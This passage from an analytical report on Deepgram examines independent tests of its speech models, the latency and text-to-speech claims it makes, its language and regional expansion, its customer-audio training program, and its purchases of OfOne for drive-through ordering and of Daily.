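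Background speech caused Nova-3 far more trouble. Turning on the television raised its error rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 7 to 8 for AssemblyAI's two models and under 3 for Zoom's. With several people talking, Nova-3 left out 93.5% of the words. An agent that gets no text can ask the caller to repeat, which is safer than acting on wrong words. Callers also normally hold the phone close, so a real call with the television on should go better than this test. But the result suggests that Nova-3 may work poorly with a microphone across a noisy room.

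Nova-3 was also weaker on names, transcribing 81.4% of the words in them correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. It was the only system whose gap was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Names are so rare that the gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to Nova-3's error rate, but a wrong surname can stop an agent from finding a patient's record. Deepgram lets customers supply up to 100 names or other terms in advance to help with this, but the test did not use that option.

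Mansoor and colleagues also made 100 two-language recordings by joining clips in English and another language, with a 0.3-second pause between them. With only English selected, Nova-3 lost the other language in 99 of them, usually writing nothing in its place. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe lost a language in seven. Some customers may want an English-only setting to filter out other languages, but others could lose half of what a bilingual caller says.

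The losses fell to 40 when the researchers used Deepgram's multi-language mode. That mode doesn't cover Arabic or Mandarin, which probably accounts for most of the remaining losses, since those two languages appeared in about 40 recordings. In a third of the recordings with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin, Nova-3 wrote that language in Latin letters, often as similar-sounding syllables. A program that checks only for missing text would not catch this error.

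When the researchers selected the right language for each recording, Nova-3 did better in some languages than in English. Its error rate was 3.3% in Mandarin, close to the best result of 2.7%, and 14.4% in Urdu, the second-lowest result. It averaged 17.1% across the ten sets other than Urdu, compared with 11.8% for the best system, Google's Gemini. Each set had only 20 clips, so small differences mean little.

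The study tested Nova-3, not Flux, and most of its English results come from one person reading aloud. People pause and correct themselves more when they speak without a script. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own speech recognition model. The company also has commercial relationships with some of the suppliers they tested. But they published their own English recordings, all the English transcripts and the code, so Deepgram can check the results.

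Dictation also differs from answering calls. A repeated word or a number in the wrong form annoys someone who wants to send the text as it is, but rarely affects how a language model answers a call. The results for names and background noise matter for both uses.

### Speech affected by motor disorders

Some callers have dysarthria, which is slurred or slow speech caused by damage to the nervous system. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial systems on 732 recordings of people with dysarthria. The eight speakers had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and each recording contained at least three words. The study used standard clean-up rules and capped the error rate for each recording at 100%.

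| Severity | Speakers | Nova-3 | Nova-3 Medical | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Moderate | 2 | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Severe | 4 | 64.0% | 63.9% | 51.8% |

Nova-3 came sixth, fourth and fifth of the eight systems. It was usable for people with mild dysarthria, but no system was usable for those with severe dysarthria, because even the best got about half the words wrong. Nova-3 Medical, a version Deepgram adapted for healthcare, was no better overall. Alsayegh and Masood suggest that the adaptation helps with medical terms but not with unusual speech.

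Deepgram's two models were also the only ones that returned no text for some recordings, a combined 14 of severe speech. The researchers counted each of these as 100% errors, but leaving them out would improve the two models' average for severe speech by only about one point.

The test had so few speakers that the systems could easily rank differently with another group. Alsayegh and Masood ran it in September 2025, and suppliers may have updated their models since. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, so results over a phone line would probably be worse.

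### How long Nova-3 takes

Deepgram's *measuring streaming latency* advertises a latency under 300 milliseconds for Nova-3. Artificial Analysis measured 60 milliseconds. In March 2026, Qiu and colleagues found medians of 337 to 509 milliseconds, with a best case of 184. Mansoor and colleagues measured a median of 357 milliseconds, the second shortest among the nine systems hosted by their suppliers. All three groups found Nova-3 quick, but only Artificial Analysis found a typical latency under 300 milliseconds.

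Distance probably explains much of the disagreement. In a second run, Mansoor and colleagues measured a median wait of 522 milliseconds, including 309 for a signal to travel to Deepgram and back. The remaining 213 milliseconds was the shortest of the nine, though repeat runs varied by up to 320 milliseconds and the travel times used for some rivals were probably too low. Deepgram's limit is plausible only for a customer near its computers.

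The size of Flux's lead over Nova-3 is also uncertain. It was 40 milliseconds in Artificial Analysis' test, but Coval's *Best Speech-to-Text Providers in 2026* reports 450 to 470 milliseconds. One possible reason is that Artificial Analysis requests each model's final text as soon as the speech ends, while in ordinary use Nova-3 waits for a pause. Deepgram listed Coval's chief executive as a speaker at its October event, so the two companies have some connection.

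Flux may have since lost its lead on Coval's ranking. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 14 September a service from Nari Labs ranked first there for speed, at a median of 44 milliseconds, and second for accuracy, with 3.6% errors. Kim works for Nari Labs and cites a single day's results. The service runs Qwen3-ASR, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, so Nari Labs didn't have to train its own speech recognition model to rank this high.

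### Why the rankings change

A model's ranking can vary widely between tests. Qwen3-ASR came second for accuracy on Coval's list but tied with Nova-3 for last place in Mansoor and colleagues' test on quiet English recordings. The two tests used different recordings, scoring methods and software to run the model.

Rankings vary with the type of audio, even within one test. In Artificial Analysis' results, ElevenLabs led on voice agent clips, AssemblyAI on parliamentary speeches and Cartesia on earnings calls. Cartesia came first overall by 0.05 points, so weighting the voice agent clips heavily enough would put ElevenLabs ahead. Artificial Analysis added the voice agent clips in February 2026 and dropped a set of meeting recordings with poor transcripts.

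The software around a model can matter more than the model. When Mansoor and colleagues put a silence detector in front of their own copy of Whisper, the detector discarded whispered speech as silence. The error rate on whispers rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, although the model had not changed. A business that tests a supplier's model in isolation may therefore get quite different results once the model is part of an agent.

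The standard text clean-up changed the systems' error rates but barely changed their order. Nova-3's error rate on quiet English fell by 4 points when Mansoor and colleagues scored it against the reader's actual words, and by about 2.5 points when they applied the standard clean-up. If the two effects added up, Nova-3 would score about 7%, close to Artificial Analysis' 6.7%. A supplier's own clean-up can change the order, however. ElevenLabs came ninth of eleven with its default settings, at 12.8%. With its setting for removing repeats, its error rate fell to 5.1%, lower than any system's rate at default settings.

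The reference transcripts used to score models can also contain errors. Pipecat's speech-to-text test set contains 897 turns from conversations with voice agents, and Kim notes that Google's Gemini wrote the reference transcripts. If Gemini got a name wrong, the test counts the same mistake as correct and the right name as an error. Deepgram's planned purchase of Daily, which makes Pipecat, would also link the company to a test that developers use to compare it with its rivals.

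Buyers disagree about how much speed matters. Flux is the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' tests but ranks poorly on errors. The fastest model may be best for a caller who only has to say yes or no, but a caller reading out an insurance number would be better served by one that takes 70 milliseconds longer and makes half as many mistakes.

### Flux TTS and the Audio Turing Test

Deepgram also uses word error rates to advertise its voices. Scarlett reports a median of 2.2% for Flux TTS, about half of ElevenLabs' rate and a third of Cartesia's. On difficult text, such as drug names and account numbers, the rate was 3.4%, 47% below the next-best model's, which must have been about 6.4%.

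Testers usually measure this by transcribing the artificial voice with a speech recognition model and comparing the transcript with the original text. The error rate therefore includes mistakes by both the voice and the recognition model. Scarlett doesn't describe the method or name the recognition model. In Mansoor and colleagues' study, the eleven systems had error rates of 0.9% to 2.5% on people speaking normally in a studio, so much of the 2.2% could come from the recognition model. The comparison with rivals is still useful if Deepgram tested every voice the same way, but it measures only whether the words are clear, not whether the voice sounds human.

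Deepgram has set itself the harder goal of passing an "Audio Turing Test at scale in 2026". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In an audio version, people could judge short clips, which would mainly test the voice, or hold a phone conversation, which would also test timing and the language model's answers. A description of Deepgram's products on the website Ataiva applies the phrase to "autonomous agents", which suggests a conversation. Deepgram does not appear to have published the rules, the pass mark or what it means by "at scale".

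The pass mark matters because people also often mistake real voices for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on real recordings and on speech from 138 artificial voice systems. Listeners correctly identified real speech only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in 2021. If listeners took Deepgram's agent for a person 64% of the time, it would match the real people in that study. A fair test therefore has to compare the agent with real people on the same kind of call.

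By early December, Deepgram had apparently published no result for the Audio Turing Test. The obvious occasion to announce one was its Deepgram Speak event on 29 October, which it had advertised by promising that voice AI was "about to pass its biggest milestone yet", without naming the test. The two main announcements there were the purchase of Daily and the Real-Time Context Standard, the protocol for sharing details that a transcript leaves out.

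## Expansion abroad: languages, regions and where the audio is processed

Deepgram built its voice agent models for English first, and it raised the Series C partly to sell them abroad. Sophia reported in January 2026 that the company planned to enter new markets in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region and make large computer purchases. Stephenson told Slator that he also wanted to reach more than 100 "fully supported" languages and dialects.

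By December, Deepgram had opened regional services in Australia and India and roughly doubled the number of languages it could transcribe. But its Flux models, which it recommends for voice agents, could both transcribe and generate speech in only ten languages outside early access. Deepgram opened its European service on 3 December 2025 (Deepgram, 2025), a day before the date Nasdaq Private Market gives for the Series C, so the new money is very unlikely to have paid for that launch.

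Deepgram has not disclosed how much it spent on computers, and it doesn't seem to have announced an office abroad. Its October press release, reprinted in Releasebot's *Deepgram Release Notes* (2026), lists an outside agency, Tyto PR, as the press contact for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Deepgram may be relying partly on AVP's contacts for European sales.

### What a new language takes

A speech recognition model learns from recordings. Deepgram's *Model Improvement Partnership Program* says a model needs hundreds of thousands of hours of conversation for a language (100,000 hours is more than 11 years), with speakers of different ages and accents and different kinds of background noise.

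Each language also has its own difficulties. French speakers run words together, so "les amis" (the friends) sounds like "lay zamee", and a model has to work out where each word ends. Many French words sound the same, such as "vert" (green) and "verre" (glass). Portuguese differs so much in sound and vocabulary between Brazil and Portugal that Deepgram treats the difference as a separate problem.

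The transcript then has to follow written conventions, such as writing "three hundred" as "300". Rules for one language rarely work in another. German speakers, for example, say 97 as "seven and ninety". In May 2026, Deepgram (2026) offered number formatting in eight of the ten languages that its multilingual Nova-3 model then covered. It added Japanese in October, but Hindi still had no number formatting. Across all its transcription models, Deepgram now formats numbers in 20 languages, about a fifth of those it can transcribe.

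Text-to-speech has the same problem in reverse, because "3/4" can mean 3 April, March 4 or three quarters. Flux TTS reads numbers, dates and abbreviations correctly in ten languages. In the other 32, all in early access, the developer has to write them out in words. An agent's language model can probably do this if instructed to, but if it misses one, the agent could garble an appointment time.

Turn detection also needs separate work for each language, because pitch and word order mark the end of a turn differently. Japanese sentences usually end with the verb, for instance, so a model trained only on English could be wrong about when a Japanese speaker has finished. This probably helps explain why Flux covers far fewer languages than Nova-3.

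| Product | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription in a language chosen in advance | Over 50 languages | About 100 |
| Nova-3 Multilingual, which identifies the language itself | 10 | 55 |
| Flux speech-to-text | English only | 10, plus 31 in early access |
| Aura-2 text-to-speech | 7 | 7 |
| Flux TTS | Not yet released | 10, plus 32 in early access |

Deepgram added five of Aura-2's seven languages in December 2025, just before it announced the round. Flux TTS started with only English in August 2026 and gained its other languages in October.

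For transcription, Deepgram has reached Stephenson's target. In late November, Deepgram's *Models & languages overview* listed 100 entries for Nova-3 in single-language mode. Four were variants, such as Swiss German and Flemish, but Deepgram soon added four more languages, including Odia and Western Frisian. If "fully supported" means that an agent can hold a conversation, the count is ten. Flux speech-to-text is generally available in the same languages in which Flux TTS can read numbers.

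Deepgram added 36 of Nova-3's languages in one release on 16 November. Some, such as Swahili and Yoruba, have tens of millions of speakers, but others, such as Taita in southern Kenya, have far fewer. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded Taita conversation are unlikely to exist, so Deepgram probably trained that model on much less. Buyers should test it before using it for calls.

Deepgram's uneven language coverage affects customers in Spain, where companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply with a law on customer service in regional languages, according to Greater Birmingham Chambers' *Spain's new language compliance law* (2026). Deepgram's post on the law explains that it covers energy, phone and financial companies of any size, and applies to voice agents as well as staff. Nova-3 can transcribe Catalan, Basque and Galician, but Aranese, which the law also covers, is not on its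 list of languages. Of these languages, Flux supports only Catalan, in early access, and its Catalan voices can't yet read out the amount on a bill properly. To reply in Basque or Galician, a company needs recorded messages, a person or another supplier's voice.

### When a caller changes language

In April 2026, Deepgram released Flux Multilingual, which added Spanish, French, German, Hindi, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese, Italian and Dutch to Flux speech-to-text. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deepgram expands Flux to 10 languages with mid-call switching for voice agents* (2026), developers had often combined several transcription models with a language detector and code to choose between the models, which added delay. Flux Multilingual does this in one model and can follow a speaker who switches languages mid-sentence.

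By default, the model identifies the language from the sound. A developer can also send a language hint, which makes it favour one or more languages without excluding the rest. Selecting English in Nova-3 is much stricter, and in Mansoor and colleagues' test that setting nearly always lost the second language.

Deepgram's *Flux STT Multilingual & language prompting* suggests starting a call without a language hint and adding one once the caller has spoken. If the caller says "Hola, necesito ayuda con mi cuenta" ("Hello, I need help with my account"), Flux reports Spanish at the end of the turn, and the customer's program sets Spanish as the hint. Flux orders the languages in each turn by word count, so when a later turn is mostly English, English comes first and the program changes the hint.

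With this method, the hint always comes one turn late. Flux transcribes the caller's opening sentence, which often gives the reason for the call, without any hint. When a caller switches from Spanish to English, Flux transcribes the first English turn with a Spanish hint. A business whose callers mostly speak one of two languages can avoid this by giving both hints from the start.

Deepgram promised "monolingual-grade accuracy across languages" in its launch announcement. Its documentation is more cautious, offering "near-monolingual accuracy" with hints and still recommending the English-only model for calls in English.

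The agent also has to change its voice when the caller changes language. Each Flux TTS voice speaks only one language, so if the caller moves from Spanish to English, the program must choose an English voice, which takes effect on the agent's next turn (Deepgram, 2026). The agent may then sound like a different person. A few of the older Aura-2 voices can speak both Spanish and English, according to Deepgram's *Models & languages overview* for text-to-speech.

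### Why location matters

Processing audio far from the caller adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Sydney is about 12,000 kilometres from Los Angeles, so a signal needs at least 120 milliseconds to go there and back. If an Australian company's program sends a caller's audio to California for transcription and later sends the text of the reply there to be turned into speech, the caller waits for two round trips, or at least 240 milliseconds. That would lengthen the fastest ordinary reply with Flux from about 636 milliseconds to about 876, past the 800 at which Deepgram expects callers to notice the delay.

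The other reason is legal. A call to a hospital can contain a name, an illness and a recognizable voice. The hospital is the "controller" of this data, so it decides how the data is used and answers for it. Deepgram is the "processor" that handles it on the hospital's behalf. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations send personal data to other countries only under certain conditions. Australian Privacy Principle 8 makes an organization that sends personal information abroad accountable for how the recipient treats it.

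According to Deepgram's *Data Privacy Compliance*, Australia's My Health Records Act requires all processing to take place in Australia, including staff viewing the data. Deepgram writes that in fields such as healthcare and finance, a guarantee of local processing can decide whether a project passes review.

### The regional endpoints

An endpoint is the internet address that a customer's program sends requests to. A customer who wants local processing changes this address and keeps the same account and prices.

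| Region | Generally available | Can a language model supplied through Deepgram run there? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | December 2025 | Yes, from OpenAI or Google |
| Australia | June 2026 | No |
| India | Second half of 2026 | No |
| United States | November 2026 | Depends on the supplier |

The last column matters to anyone who buys a whole voice agent. In Australia and India, Deepgram recognizes and generates speech locally, but the transcript still goes to a language model abroad. That reduces the gain in speed and may break rules that require data to stay in the country. A customer could avoid this by supplying a language model that runs locally. The new endpoints are much more useful to companies that only want transcription.

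If a region's computers are unavailable, requests fail instead of going to another region, so customers who need the legal guarantee accept a greater risk of an outage. Deepgram's *Regional endpoints* says that each region has its own limit on simultaneous requests, and asks customers to contact the company before moving live traffic. Capacity in the newer regions may still be small. Features can also arrive late. When Deepgram released the new Flux TTS languages in October, it left out the Australian endpoint, so Flux TTS could speak only English there.

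The worldwide network that Stephenson described in January was still mostly a plan in December. The default endpoint processes everything in the United States. Deepgram plans to serve it from several parts of the world to reduce delay, and may begin after 31 January 2027. American customers who need their data to stay in the country have until then to move to the US endpoint.

Deepgram says a regional endpoint does not make it "immune to foreign legal process", and American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. For customers with stricter needs, Deepgram recommends self-hosting or Deepgram Dedicated, a separate system for a single customer in a chosen country. Self-hosting seems to offer stronger protection, because Deepgram manages the Dedicated system.

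### Customer audio as training data

Audio sent to a regional endpoint may still leave that region because of Deepgram's Model Improvement Program. Unless a customer opts out, Deepgram keeps the audio and transcripts it handles, along with the text and audio of synthetic speech, and may use them to train its models, possibly in another region. In January 2026, Deepgram (2026) advertised the European endpoint as offering "processing that remains fully inside the EU legal boundary". According to its current documentation, this is true only of requests that opt out.

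To opt out, a developer adds the setting mip_opt_out=true to each request, or to the opening message of a voice agent session. Deepgram then keeps the content only as long as needed to process the request, though it still records how the customer used the service. Customers can check the setting in their usage logs. Because the setting applies to one request at a time, a developer who forgets it in one part of a program may unknowingly let Deepgram keep recordings. Customers can ask Deepgram to enforce it for the whole account, which seems safer for a hospital or bank.

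Deepgram warned on an older support page that opting out of its Model Improvement Program would raise a customer's rates. Since March 2026, opting out has not affected list prices, according to Deepgram's *Model Improvement Program pricing update* (2026). Customers who stay in get faster support, earlier access to new models and, Deepgram argues, models that work better on calls like theirs.

Deepgram calls the program voluntary, but its customers make the choice, and most of the voices belong to callers who have never heard of Deepgram. Customers can be stricter than the default. TechSmith, which uses Deepgram in its Audiate software, opts its users out unless they tick a box, according to its *Opting In To Improve Speech-to-Text Results*. Deepgram also claims that there is "no risk of any data leakage" from a trained model because the model doesn't store its training data. That claim is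 too strong, since researchers have made other neural networks reproduce parts of their training data.

The program is valuable because real calls are hard to get, especially in languages Deepgram has only recently begun to offer. But the customers who most need a European or Australian endpoint are the most likely to opt out. Hospitals and banks abroad may therefore bring in revenue but little new training audio.

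### Self-hosting and isolated machines

Customers who self-host can keep the audio on their own machines throughout. Nick Mann, a technical program manager at Deepgram, told theCUBE that a large percentage of customers do so (Faye, 2026). Others can run the models inside their own Amazon cloud account, an option Deepgram announced in November 2025 (Deepgram, 2025).

Deepgram supplies four programs for self-hosting. One receives requests, and another, the engine, runs the models. Judging by their names, the other two check the customer's licence and count usage for billing. They may need to contact Deepgram occasionally, but they wouldn't have to send it any audio. Customers also get the model files from Deepgram, and have to request new ones for extra languages or improved models. They can also wait longer for new features. When Nova-3 Multilingual grew to 55 languages in October, the new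 version ran only in Deepgram's cloud.

Deepgram's *Deploying Flux TTS* specifies a recent Nvidia data centre chip, such as an L4 or H100, and at least 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory, because the engine uses up to 60 while it loads the model. Each Flux TTS engine can use only one chip, and Deepgram tells customers to run speech-to-text on a separate chip because the models would otherwise compete for memory. A self-hosted agent therefore needs at least two such chips for speech, plus whatever its language model requires. The engine also will not start without a second model that watermarks the audio with a hidden signal, which can later identify the speech as artificial.

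Two partners help Deepgram sell such systems. Dell supplies Deepgram's own infrastructure and runs its models in a lab for Dell customers. Fortanix, a data security company known for confidential computing, works with Deepgram on private voice systems for regulated industries. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. On a customer's premises, it could protect callers' data and keep Deepgram's model files from being copied.

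Mann wants to go further and run the models on air-gapped laptops, which have no connection to any outside network. His example was the laptops that students take to school, though intelligence agencies of the kind In-Q-Tel serves might want such machines too. He described this as a goal rather than an existing product. The smallest system he mentioned was a compact Nvidia GB10 computer that answers a small business's phone. Flux TTS, Deepgram's newest voice model, needs several times the memory of a typical student laptop just to start, so Deepgram would have to make it much smaller first.

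## Buying OfOne and automating restaurant orders

Deepgram also wanted to use the new money to buy other companies, and it announced its purchase of OfOne on the same day as the round. OfOne was a San Francisco company whose software took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. It had gone through Y Combinator in early 2023, and Y Combinator's *OfOne* lists a team of five. The founders, Will Edwards and Adam Proschek, came from Crew, which sold a staff messaging app to chains such as Taco Bell until the payments company Square bought it in 2021. In a job advertisement, OfOne claimed to be helping "top-50 restaurant chains" but named none.

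Deepgram did not publish the price or say whether it paid in cash or shares. OfOne had a team of five, so the price was probably small compared with the $130 million Deepgram raised. Y Combinator had backed both companies. The OfOne team joined Deepgram, and Edwards became general manager of a new business, Deepgram for Restaurants, which uses OfOne's technology.

That business now covers much more than the drive-through. Deepgram's *The full voice stack for restaurants* also lists phone and kiosk ordering, table reservations, an earpiece that answers employees' questions about recipes and stock, and analysis of recorded orders. OfOne sold restaurants a finished order-taker, but Deepgram's *The only Voice AI platform building for restaurant tech* is written for engineers, who can use the company's models or adapt its sample applications. In an overview of the market, Deepgram describes sellers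 of finished order-takers, such as Hi Auto, Arc and Presto, as companies it wants to supply, although, as with Vapi, it also competes with them.

### From the lane to the till

Suppose a driver says, "Two cheeseburgers, one with no onions, and a large Coke. Actually, make the Coke a medium."

The drive-through microphone picks up the engine, the wind and the passengers as well as the driver. Deepgram's software filters out some of the noise before Nova-3 or Flux transcribes the audio. CoderLegion's *Building Production Voice AI*, which reports what Deepgram's engineers learned from drive-throughs, lists overlapping speech among the most common causes of failure. If a child in the back seat shouts "nuggets", the transcript may include an item the driver didn't order. Nova-3 did badly in Mansoor and colleagues' test with a distant microphone and several people talking, but the test did not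 cover restaurant audio, which Deepgram uses to train its restaurant models.

Product names cause other errors. A word like "Baconator", a Wendy's burger, is rare in a general speech model's training data, so the model could transcribe it as "bacon later". Deepgram lets a restaurant send its menu terms along with the audio, which makes the model more likely to choose them, without retraining.

A language model then matches the words to items the restaurant sells. Menu files arrive in several formats, with duplicates and inconsistent structures, as Sessions explains in *Menu Data is Like a Box of Chocolates*. "Cheeseburger" might appear once on its own, once in a meal and once in a children's box. Deepgram converts each menu to a standard format and tracks which items have run out.

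The software stores the order as a list, called a cart, and can make mistakes at this stage even with a perfect transcript. It has to put the two cheeseburgers on separate lines because only one comes without onions. When the driver changes the size of the Coke, the software has to update the drink already in the cart, not add a second one.

After each turn, the software checks the cart against the menu. This catches items that aren't on the menu, but not menu items the customer didn't want. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), one mystery shopper (a tester who poses as a customer) asked an AI for chili instead of fries with a combo meal, but received and paid for both.

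As a last check, the software reads the order back or shows it on a screen. It then sends the cart to the till, which passes it to the kitchen. If the customer asks for a person or says something unusual, an employee takes over. Employees can also listen in and correct an order in progress.

### Containment and accuracy

Deepgram's announcement credits OfOne with "more than 95% containment", which is the share of orders the software finished without an employee stepping in. VideoSDK's *Open Source AI Voice Agent SDK*, a software directory, lists OfOne with "93% AI order automation accuracy". That probably means that 93% of orders were right, although it could also mean that the software handled 93% of them. Neither source names a restaurant or gives the number of orders.

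If both figures apply to the same 1,000 orders, the software finishes 950, employees finish 50, and 70 of the 1,000 are wrong. Employees could have finished between 0 and 50 of the wrong orders, so the software finishes between 880 and 930 orders (88% to 93%) correctly on its own.

A supplier can raise containment by making its software ask for help less often, at the risk of more wrong orders. In Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), mystery shoppers made 120 visits to drive-throughs with voice AI. Orders were right 81% of the time when the AI took the whole order and 95% of the time when an employee took over, even though employees mostly stepped in for harder orders, such as those with special requests. Employees took over only about 25 orders, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

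Containment is also harder to interpret because employees can correct orders. If an employee fixes the cart while the software keeps talking, the customer never notices a handoff, and a supplier could count the order as contained. Deepgram has not explained how it counts such orders.

Measured order accuracy depends on what the tester checks. A supplier may compare the recording of the customer's order with the order that reached the till. Mystery shoppers check the food they receive, so they also count the kitchen's mistakes.

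Some suppliers may quote accuracy per item, which gives a higher number. If software gets each item right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a four-item order is entirely right is

0.98⁴ = 0.922, or about 92%

so about one customer in 13 gets something wrong. If each item also comes with one change, such as "no onions", and the software gets 98% of those right, the figure falls to 0.98⁸, or 85%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one passing truck can spoil several items in the same order. Somewhat more orders would therefore be entirely right than the formula predicts.

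Two other sources give context for OfOne's figures. Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru* reports both measures for a pilot of Hi Auto's software at a chicken chain. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives results from a separate Intouch study at Bojangles, another chicken chain that uses Hi Auto. The containment figures below exclude mystery shoppers' visits where the AI didn't take any of the order.

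| System | Measured by | Orders finished without staff | Orders right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfOne | Supplier | Over 95% | 93% |
| Hi Auto pilot at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken | Supplier | Over 94% | 95% |
| Hi Auto at Bojangles, 2025 | Mystery shoppers | 97% | Not given |
| Three chains, summer 2025 | Mystery shoppers | 77% | 82.5% |
| Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, summer 2026 | Mystery shoppers | 84% | 90.8% |

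The Bojangles result suggests that containment above 95% is possible. However, if the study split its 120 visits equally among three chains, the 3% of Bojangles visits where employees stepped in amounts to one visit out of 40. In the same study, employees stepped in on 30% of visits at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's.

The 90.8% for 2026 is 109 correct orders out of 120. In 28 of the 120 visits, the AI took no part of the order, and in another 15, employees finished it. The AI finished the remaining 77 orders alone. Even if all 11 wrong orders were among those 77, it got 86% of them right, which is better than the previous year's 81%. Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat something.

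PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a QSR Magazine report in which AI at the same three chains completed only 40% of orders without an employee, double the share a year earlier. That is much lower than 77 out of 92, and the two reports may define a completed order differently.

### What happened at the large chains

In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Taco Bell was reconsidering how it used voice AI, which it then had at more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers had been posting videos of the system's mistakes. In one, a man asked for 18,000 cups of water and apparently crashed the system. A limit on quantities would have caught the order. Deepgram blames the lack of such rules for similar headlines about orders for thousands of nuggets.

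Taco Bell kept using voice AI. Its head of technology told the newspaper that the chain would advise restaurants on when to use it and when employees should monitor it or take over, since a person might do better when the queue was long. By July 2026, Taco Bell had voice AI from the supplier Omilia at more than 890 drive-throughs in 38 states and was still expanding, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026).

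Fortune (2026) reported that McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering with IBM in 2024 and now works with Google on AI. It has since returned to automated ordering with ArchIQ, a system it plans to introduce in the United States from 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) notes that ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window. This could catch a missing burger whether the AI or the kitchen made the mistake.

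Presto's case shows most clearly how containment figures can mislead. In 2023 the company disclosed that workers outside the restaurants, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of its orders. Restaurant employees rarely had to step in, so the system looked far more automated than it was. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors about how much its product relied on people. Presto survived, and Deepgram's market overview still lists it as a supplier.

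The largest voice AI deployments have moved past the pilot stage. Hi Auto says its software runs in about 1,000 restaurants and takes more than 100 million orders a year. Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain, takes 1.1 million orders a month with voice AI and plans to use it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. Its employees now step in half as often as they did in January.

Only 6% of restaurants used AI to take customers' orders, according to an industry survey published in February 2026 and reported by Restaurant Dive. Chick-fil-A's chief executive has ruled it out because he considers human contact central to the chain's hospitality (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*). Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs of the 13 chains in Intouch's 2026 study, at just over seven minutes a visit, but 98% of shoppers were satisfied.

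### What a restaurant saves and what Deepgram earns

OfOne told restaurant owners it could save them $60,000 a year in wages per restaurant. That was almost the whole cost of paying someone to take drive-through orders, which OfOne put at $14 an hour for 12 hours a day. At that rate, the annual cost is $61,320.

Deepgram now claims to save each restaurant four to six hours of work per day. At the same wage, those hours are worth about $20,000 to $31,000 a year, or between a third and a half of OfOne's figure. A restaurant saves this money only if it schedules fewer hours. If the employee packs bags instead, the benefit has to come from faster service or higher sales.

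Deepgram claims that automating orders makes service 25% faster and the average order worth 10% more. In 2026, Intouch's shoppers found almost no difference in speed at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Visits took 5 minutes 14 seconds at restaurants with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains in the main study.

The claim about sales has more support, because software offers extras more consistently than employees do. Shoppers received a suggestion on 79.2% of visits to the AI restaurants, 20 percentage points more than in the main study of the same chains. But if those 20 extra suggestions per 100 orders were the only cause of a 10% rise in sales, each would have to add an average of half the value of a typical order, including the suggestions customers refuse. Lazarus (2026) reports that Arc claims a smaller rise of 4% to 5%, but even that would require each extra suggestion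 to add at least a fifth of the value of a typical order. A chain whose employees rarely suggest anything could gain more.

An executive at Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, described a different benefit, saying that voice AI helps keep employees by making the job easier, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Omilia reported early signs of lower staff turnover, with sales "on par or better", a much weaker sales claim than Deepgram's.

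Deepgram doesn't publish prices for its restaurant product, but its list price for voice agents, $0.075 a minute, gives a rough idea of the cost. Hi Auto's figures imply about 100,000 orders per restaurant per year. If each order takes a minute, a restaurant would pay Deepgram 100,000 × $0.075 = $7,500 a year. That is well below even the lower estimate of the wages saved, so buying the product can make sense for a restaurant that does cut staff hours.

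By the same calculation, a deployment in 1,000 restaurants, the size of Hi Auto's, would bring Deepgram about $7.5 million a year, or 7.5% of the annualized revenue it reported in August. Large chains would probably negotiate a lower price, and those that only buy speech recognition would pay far less.

### Deepgram's restaurant customers

By early December, Deepgram had apparently not named a single restaurant chain that used the new product. It advertises the technology as the same one that powers "the world's largest pizza and burger chains". Sessions describes two clients in *Enterprise restaurant brands deserve frontier voice AI models*, but only as a fried chicken chain and a pastry brand. Deepgram's market overview lists Taco Bell, Krispy Kreme, Starbucks and Burger King among the chains building or testing voice AI, but doesn't call them customers.

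Deepgram's published results don't name any restaurants either. Under the heading "The receipts, restaurant by restaurant", the company gives only one figure each for labour, sales and speed. Large chains often keep their suppliers secret, so Deepgram may have customers it doesn't name. But without names, outsiders can't check whether OfOne's 95% containment has held up since the purchase.

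## Buying Daily, the maker of Pipecat

On 29 October 2026, Deepgram announced that it was buying Daily. Developers use Daily's tools to build voice agents for any industry, whereas OfOne gave Deepgram a product for only one. Daily runs a network that carries live audio and video, and its engineers created Pipecat, a free framework that connects the parts of a voice agent.

### The terms

Neither company disclosed the price, according to *‘Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental’* (Dina, 2026). Daily probably cost far more than OfOne because it had raised more than $62 million from investors, but a company can sell for much more or much less than it raised. If Deepgram paid $62 million in cash, that would be nearly half of the Series C. If it paid the same amount in new shares at the January valuation, Daily's owners would get between 4% and 5% of Deepgram.

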